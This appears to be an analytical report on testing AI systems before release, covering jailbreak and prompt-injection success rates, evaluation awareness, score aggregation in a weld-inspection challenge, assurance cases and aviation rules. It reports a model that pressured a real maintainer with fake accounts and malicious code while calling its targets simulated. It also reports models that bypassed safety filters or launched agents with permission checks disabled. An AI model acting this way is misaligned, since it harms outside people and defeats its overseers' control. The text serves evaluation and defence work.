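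In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, meaning its filters block some harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one.

When malicious users are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false, as in screening for a rare disease. If 100 of a million sessions are malicious, a filter that stops 99% of those and 1% of the rest stops 99 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards of an earlier version, Fable 5, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average share of sessions wrongly interrupted must therefore also be below 5%, but this figure doesn't show how many harmful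 requests got through.

Mistaken refusals also reduce consistency. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure because their questions were harmless. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of this result depends on how hard the testers looked, just as a failed attack on an image classifier proves little unless the attack was designed for that classifier's defence. A user who is refused can learn from the reply, reword the request and try again. People can also share a method that works, so one expert's success may let many others get the same help.

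A pass mark such as "fewer than 1% of harmful requests succeed" is inadequate for the most dangerous uses. Someone who needs only one success can make several hundred attempts, although the developer may notice and close the account. A better threshold would specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand, for example "no working method found after 500 hours of work by specialists who know how the safeguards operate".

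### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that reads web pages and e-mails takes in text written by strangers. The text reaches the model in much the same form as the user's instructions, so the agent may act on a command hidden in it. This attack is usually called prompt injection. To test for it, a tester plants an instruction in a document or web page, gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading it, and checks whether the agent follows the instruction.

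Figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how much robustness depends on the setting. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and was 57.1% with them.

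The growth from 17.8% to 78.6% can't be worked out from the first figure alone. Two invented agents have the same success rate for a single attempt:

| | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent P: 18% of tasks are always vulnerable, and the rest never are | 18% | 18% |
| Agent Q: every attempt on every task has an 18% chance | 18% | 86% |

Opus 4.6 was somewhere between the two. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would have been practically certain, so some targets must have been much harder than others. A report that gives only the success rate for a single attempt doesn't show which kind of agent the company has.

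Later models are much more resistant to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for these attacks.

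These results are impressive, but they don't show that the risk is zero. If the 129 scenarios were an independent sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The 2.0% rate after 15 attempts could also rise with more attempts. If an attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts, it could be as high as about 24% after 200. Real attackers do learn, so it could be higher still. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

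The threshold should therefore apply to the number of attempts an attacker can make, which may be large because someone can put the same text on thousands of web pages at almost no cost. The company can also limit the damage by restricting what the agent may read and do, and the agent's operational design domain should state those restrictions. The 0% in the programming environment and the 78.6% on the graphical interface came from the same model, so the choice of setting can matter more than a modest improvement in the model.

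### When a model treats the situation as a test

All these tests are useful only if the model behaves similarly in use. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then act differently during a test than in use.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

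cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The objection is a good one, because a release decision depends on the effect more than on the percentage. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds six violations, all of them among the 570 with a score below 6. The overall rate is 0.6%, but among those 570 it is 1.1%. If the model behaved in use as it did in the 570, the audit would have understated the problem by a little under half.

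That error would be tolerable for many purposes, but the calculation assumes that the 570 are free of awareness and otherwise similar to the rest. Both assumptions are uncertain, because scores from 2 to 5 include cases where awareness is present but not linked to any action, and the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting. A more direct method is to use the performance-drop test with realism as the perturbation, running the same scenario with and without the signs that it is a test and comparing the results.

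Evaluators should be wary of the common excuse that a model behaved badly in a test only because it took the situation for a simulation, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attempt caused no harm.

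*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation from the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

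Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This is sound advice, since the original targets were real and the model's belief that they were simulated did not protect anyone. However, the advice does not address good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test, which is still weak evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

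Evidence from real work can fill part of that gap. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, or started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Such monitoring avoids artificial scenarios, but it detects only behaviour the monitor can recognise, and it covers employees rather than hostile users.

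### How the results affect release

Developers use these tests to decide whether to release a model and under what conditions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, and offered Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, the company kept the same division between general and vetted users.

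A poor result can also delay a release. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic kept an earlier Mythos model from general access for four months. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a separate six-week delay in training the next model.

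The pause is a clear case of a robustness result delaying a product. But in the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei gives neither a metric nor a threshold for "the standard". An outsider therefore can't tell how far the filters fell short, whether they later improved enough, or whether the company has lowered the standard.

Outside testers reduce this problem if they have enough access. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but outside evaluators also tested versions of the model and contributed to the launch decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that the company now also works with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among the organisations involved.

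The US government also gets access to some models before release. This arrangement is mostly out of public view, unlike the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a published law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

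In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers and the public therefore have no published list of tests or thresholds to compare with a government decision, and they can learn little about a model's robustness from its withdrawal or return.

Amodei proposes replacing voluntary arrangements with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls given the current science of risk assessment.

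## Combining attribute results into a release decision

Testing gives a company results in different units, such as a share of right answers, a response time and a calibration error. Awadid and colleagues compare the problem of combining them to combining "oranges and apples". To decide whether to release the system, the company can use multi-criteria aggregation, which converts the results into comparable scores and combines them.

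### From test results to one score

Mattioli and colleagues describe four steps: arrange the attributes in a tree, measure each one, convert every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the converted scores. On the common scale, 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 that the system fully satisfies the criterion. In symbols,

overall score = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), *u*₂(*x*₂), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

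Each *x* is a test result, each *u* converts one result to a score on the common scale, and *F* combines the scores. *F* must give 0 if every score is 0 and 1 if every score is 1, and it must never fall when a score rises.

The conversion already involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose the maker of the invented sign reader decides that 90% correct answers in rain is worth 0, 95% is worth 0.6 and 99% is worth 1, with straight lines between these points. The sign reader's result of 93.5% then converts to 0.42. If the maker had valued 95% at only 0.3, the same result would convert to 0.21. Mattioli and colleagues recommend building these scales with a method called MACBETH, in which people judge how much more attractive one level of performance is than another, and numbers are then calculated to fit their answers.

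People also have to choose *F*. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

### The weld-inspection challenge

A public competition in 2025 shows the whole procedure on a real industrial problem. At the car maker Renault, operators inspect the welds on vehicle bodies, and software that recognised good welds in photographs would leave them fewer to check. Renault had already shown that this was feasible, but CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) reports that Renault's quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds. IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge* (2025) then invited outsiders to build a better system, with a first prize of €4,000.

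Participants submitted a system that labels each photograph "OK", "KO" (defective) or "UNKNOWN". An operator reviews every photograph labeled KO or UNKNOWN. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* states the safety requirement that the system must never label a defective weld OK. Participants had few defects to learn from, since only 500 of the 22,851 images showed a defective weld, according to the competition's home page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*.

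The organisers gave each outcome a cost, which they list in the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*:

| | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Weld is good | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

Accepting a defective weld therefore costs 100 times as much as rejecting a good one. A system that estimates the probability *p* of a defect can use the table to find the cheapest answer. OK costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average and UNKNOWN costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so OK is cheaper only if *p* is below about 0.7%. KO is cheapest when *p* is above about 41%. Between these thresholds, the system should answer UNKNOWN and leave the weld to the operator.

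These costs correct a weakness of plain accuracy. A system that always answers OK is right on 97.8% of the images but has an average cost of 66 per weld. The average is 20 for a system that always answers UNKNOWN and 1 for a perfect system.

But the costs also let a system offset a mistake it should never make. Compared with marking a weld UNKNOWN, accepting a defective one adds 2,959 to the total cost and accepting a good one saves 19.6, so a system can make up for one dangerous mistake by sparing the operator from checking 151 good welds. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images*, a study that cites the challenge's data, shows how hard it is to avoid dangerous mistakes without marking too many welds as uncertain. Its method answers "uncertain" when confidence is low, then uses the costs to avoid giving that answer too often. It avoided catastrophic failures but was not the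 best method in every setting.

### Testing outside the domain and missing part of it

For robustness, the organisers altered images in four ways. The ranges they tested differ from the operational design domain:

| Condition | Operational design domain | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° |
| Shift | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels along each axis |
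| Light | 60 to 140 lumens | Darker and brighter until the weld is hard to see |
| Blur | "Variable" | Increasing until the weld is no longer visible |

The robustness tests do not match the stated domain. A weld that appears 60 pixels from its usual place is within the domain, but no robustness test covers it. A weld rotated by 20° is outside the domain, where the system is supposed to answer UNKNOWN, yet classifying it correctly raises the robustness score. A participant who followed the stated domain exactly would probably have lost points. The limits for blur and light depend on someone's judgement of when a weld is visible, so another laboratory could not easily repeat the test.

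### Six scores and a change of rules

The organisers computed six attribute scores and added them up with these weights:

| Attribute | Weight | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Error costs and classification quality, with a penalty for slow answers |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Classification quality as blur, light, rotation and shift become more severe |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | Detection of images in which the weld is not visible enough to judge |
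| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Calibration, and whether the system's probabilities help to reduce costs |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Performance on types of weld absent from the training data |
| Drift | 0.05 | Costs and detection as images gradually deteriorate |

The European Trustworthy AI Foundation also lists explainability among the quality criteria, because operators save time if the system shows them where the defect is. The formula does not include explainability, so its weight is zero.

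The published formulas contain errors that make the scores hard to reproduce. The clearest error affects calibration, which the organisers measured separately on good and defective welds. The text gives defective welds a weight of 0.8 and good ones 0.2, but the formula swaps the two. Suppose a system has a calibration error of 0.30 on defective welds and 0.05 on good ones. The uncertainty score includes the factor 1 − 2 × (weighted error), which is 0.5 with the text's weights and 0.8 with the formula's. The text is probably right, because missed defects are the main danger. Another formula gives a negative score to a system whose probabilities reduce costs, which must be a misprint.

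In June 2025 the organisers replaced precision with the F1 score, adjusted the scoring weights and stretched each attribute's scale so that a system that always answers UNKNOWN would score about 10 out of 100 and one with about 3% errors would score about 90.

Stretching an attribute's scale can change the combined result as much as changing its weight. If a raw score of 0.5 is rescaled to 0.1 and a raw score of 0.8 to 0.9, a raw gain of 0.03 adds 0.08 to the rescaled score between 0.5 and 0.8, but only 0.015 above 0.8. A developer then has good reason to work on whichever attribute is in the steep part of its scale, even if the system's main weakness is in another attribute.

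The timing of the change is also questionable. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the formula only until the development phase began, which the announced timetable put in mid-April. Either the timetable slipped or the formula changed two months into that phase, when the rules no longer allowed it. The organisers sensibly checked the new scoring on artificial submissions, including one that always answers OK. But the good examples they list have similarly low error rates in classification and in detecting unusual images, so the check could not show how the formula would score a system that is excellent in most respects and bad in one.

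The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the aggregate score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. That is still slightly below the score of the organisers' example of a good system, which has 2.5% to 5% classification errors. If such a system also had a 3% error rate on defective welds, it could accept up to 15 of the 500. The association gives no scores for individual attributes, so the 85 doesn't show how often the best system accepted a defective weld or how well it handled blur.

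### What a weighted sum can hide

Two invented weld inspectors show the problem:

| Attribute | Weight | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Other four attributes | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Inspector A gets the higher weighted score even though its robustness is about half of B's. If the production line starts to vibrate and blur the images, A is the worse choice. The weighted sum lets strengths compensate for a weakness at a fixed rate, however severe the weakness is, so a system with zero robustness and perfect scores on everything else would still get 0.75.

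The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Moving 0.02 of weight from performance to robustness puts B ahead. Few people could justify choosing a robustness weight of 0.25 over 0.27, so the order of these two systems is close to arbitrary.

Averages within the attributes hide further weaknesses. Rotation makes up 0.2 of the robustness score, which makes up 0.25 of the total, so complete failure under rotation lowers the total by only 0.05 before the scales are stretched. The "performance" score, which has a weight of 0.30, combines accuracy with speed and depends on speed much more than its name suggests. The organisers divide it by 1 + 12 × ln(1 + *t*), where *t* is the time within which the system returns 95% of its answers. If *t* is in seconds, a system that takes 0.1 seconds has its score divided by 2.1.

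### Minimum thresholds

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum for each attribute. If every score has to reach 0.60, inspector A fails on robustness and B passes. The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also applies this idea within robustness. It requires an organisation to compare the robustness in each part of the domain with that part's threshold, so good results in bright light can't make up for bad ones in dim light.

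With a minimum threshold of 0.60, a system that scores 0.59 fails and one that scores 0.60 passes, though the difference may be chance. With six independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, a good system has a 26% chance of failing at least one. Larger test sets reduce this problem. Thresholds also don't help a company choose between two systems that both pass.

### The Choquet integral

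For criteria that are not independent, Mattioli and colleagues recommend a different way to combine scores, the Choquet integral. It gives a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. For two criteria it is

score = lower score × weight of both together + (higher score − lower score) × weight of the higher-scoring criterion alone

Suppose performance and robustness are each worth 0.3 alone but 1 together, because neither is of much use without the other. A system that scores 0.95 and 0.40 gets 0.40 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.565. One that scores 0.65 on both gets 0.65. A plain average would put them in the opposite order:

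| Scores | Plain average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The method can also handle two attributes that largely measure the same thing. The company can give each a weight of 0.7 alone but give the pair a weight of only 1, so a system that does well on both does not get full credit twice. If each has a weight of 0.5 alone, the integral equals the plain average.

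With six criteria, a weighted sum needs six weights, but weighting every combination of criteria needs 62, not counting the empty set and the full set. Managers can say whether they prefer one system to another, but they would find it hard to state how much robustness, monitoring and drift are worth together without the other three. Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as work in progress in their 2023 paper, and the weld challenge two years later used a weighted sum.

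The Choquet integral discourages imbalance but does not prevent it. With the weights above, scores of 1.00 and 0.50 give 0.65, the same result as scores of 0.65 on both attributes. If a robustness score of 0.50 is dangerous, the system could still be released on its combined score. For critical systems, a company should therefore use minimum thresholds to decide which systems are acceptable and, if needed, a combined score to choose among them.

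### Should a company publish one number?

A single combined score makes systems easy to compare, and the competition could not have ranked a thousand submissions without something like it. It also makes selective reporting harder, because a supplier who must publish a total under fixed rules can't advertise excellent accuracy and leave out terrible robustness. Choosing the weights forces managers to state priorities they might otherwise apply without noticing.

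The total score is much less useful to someone with different priorities. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association, the industrial sponsor of each challenge chooses the attributes and metrics. A shipyard might care far more about new types of weld, which count for 0.05 in the challenge, than about speed, but it couldn't work out its own total from a published 85. The score also has no margin of error. Scores from before and after a change such as the one in June 2025 may not be comparable, even though both are out of 100.

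Publishing the attribute scores, weights and minimum thresholds next to the total would solve most of these problems with very little extra work. Although a total alone is acceptable for a competition, where the worst outcome is awarding a prize to the wrong team, it is inadequate for a release decision because a buyer needs to know which conditions could make the system fail.

### Assurance cases

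The main alternative to a score is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts from one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until test results or documents can support each one. For a weld inspector, the overall claim might be that letting it accept welds without review does not make the cars less safe. Part of the case could look like this, using the challenge's tests as evidence:

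| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The system almost never accepts a defective weld | Results on about 100 defective welds in the test set | Even with no mistakes, the true rate could be up to 3% |
| This holds for every position of the weld in the domain | Tests with shifted images | The shifts stop at 20 pixels, while the domain extends to 100 |
| The system answers UNKNOWN when the weld is not visible | Tests with real and artificial bad images | People selected the real images by eye |
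| Operators catch the defects that the system refers to them | None | Nobody has run a trial with operators |

The last row would not affect a weighted sum, because an attribute that nobody measured has no score. In an assurance case, the missing evidence leaves a claim without support. A total would also hide a problem in the first row. The organisers set aside 20% of the data for testing, so the test set contains about 100 of the 500 defective welds, which is too few to support anything close to "never".

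The company that wants to release a system usually writes its assurance case, and a long, well-organised argument can persuade a reviewer who doesn't notice that a claim is missing. An assurance case also has no automatic pass mark, so competent reviewers can disagree. Assurance cases and thresholds work best together, with thresholds for individual tests fixed in advance and the assurance case explaining why those tests are enough.

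### How aviation approval is developing

Aviation authorities have long based approval on a body of evidence about one design in one role, and they are now working out what evidence a learned component needs. In EASA's scheme, the requirements start from how much the system does by itself:

| Level | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
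| 1 | Assists people with information or decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the level of safety impact is a further criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. A camera that alerts pilots to "No Entry" signs would be at level 1, but the same camera would be at level 3 if it stopped the aircraft without a pilot. Even if the model and all its test scores were identical, the evidence that was enough for the alert would probably not be enough for the automatic stop, so scores that describe only the model can't settle both release decisions.

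EASA's rules are not finished. Its first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. For level 3, EASA has so far published only a concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which it opened for ten weeks of consultation in June.

The matching industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aviation equipment, are jointly preparing guidance on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Use cases and other supporting documents should follow by mid-2027.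 Until the standard is published, a developer has to agree on the evidence with the authority without it.

### When a system passes and then fails

The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, performed worse in use than its developer's test results had suggested. The developer had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of 38,455 hospital stays that found an area of 0.63. At the alarm setting they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alarms in 18% of all stays.

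Changing the alarm threshold would not have closed the gap, because the area under the curve is calculated across all thresholds. Some of the gap may come from differences in the criteria used to identify patients with sepsis in each evaluation. A hospital could have discovered the problem before relying on the alarms by testing the model on its own past records with its own definition of sepsis.

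### What remains to be done after a pass

A pass applies to the version the engineers tested, so they need to check the model again after converting it for the hardware in a factory or vehicle. ISO/IEC's draft says this check has to consider how the conversion affects each type of calculation. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, builds a second check into the development process. Engineers verify the learning process after training, then verify the model again once they have implemented it for the aircraft.

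For the weld inspector, the most useful check is to run the same images through both versions and look at every answer that changes. Three changed answers in 10,000 would hardly affect the F1 score, but if the converted version had accepted a defective weld in all three cases, the cost would rise by almost 9,000.

After release, the organisation has to check whether the conditions of use still match the domain it tested. The draft requires it to collect representative data and apply the original thresholds regularly, and to do so more often where the risk is higher. If the model continues to learn in use, the organisation also has to test each update on the old and new kinds of data, because a model can get better on new inputs while getting worse on familiar ones.

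The weld inspector makes such monitoring difficult. Operators see the welds that it rejects or can't judge, but nobody looks at the ones it accepts, which include all the dangerous mistakes. The factory could send a random sample of accepted welds to an operator. But if 1.4% of welds are defective and the system accepts 3% of those, an operator would have to examine about 2,300 accepted welds to find one mistake. Adding photographs of known defects to the normal flow would give an estimate of the rate of missed defects much sooner, as long as the known defects resemble new ones.

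In a full re-evaluation, evaluators repeat the original tests, take account of the monitoring results, and record how the model and its domain have changed. A change outside the model can also make re-evaluation necessary. CEA-List describes how the gas company Air Liquide improved software that counts bottles at night and in bad weather. Its engineers removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and made night scenes look like day, without retraining the model. Precision rose above 98%, but the model was now receiving images altered by other software. Earlier robustness results for the model alone would not cover cases where that software removes part of a bottle along with the snow.
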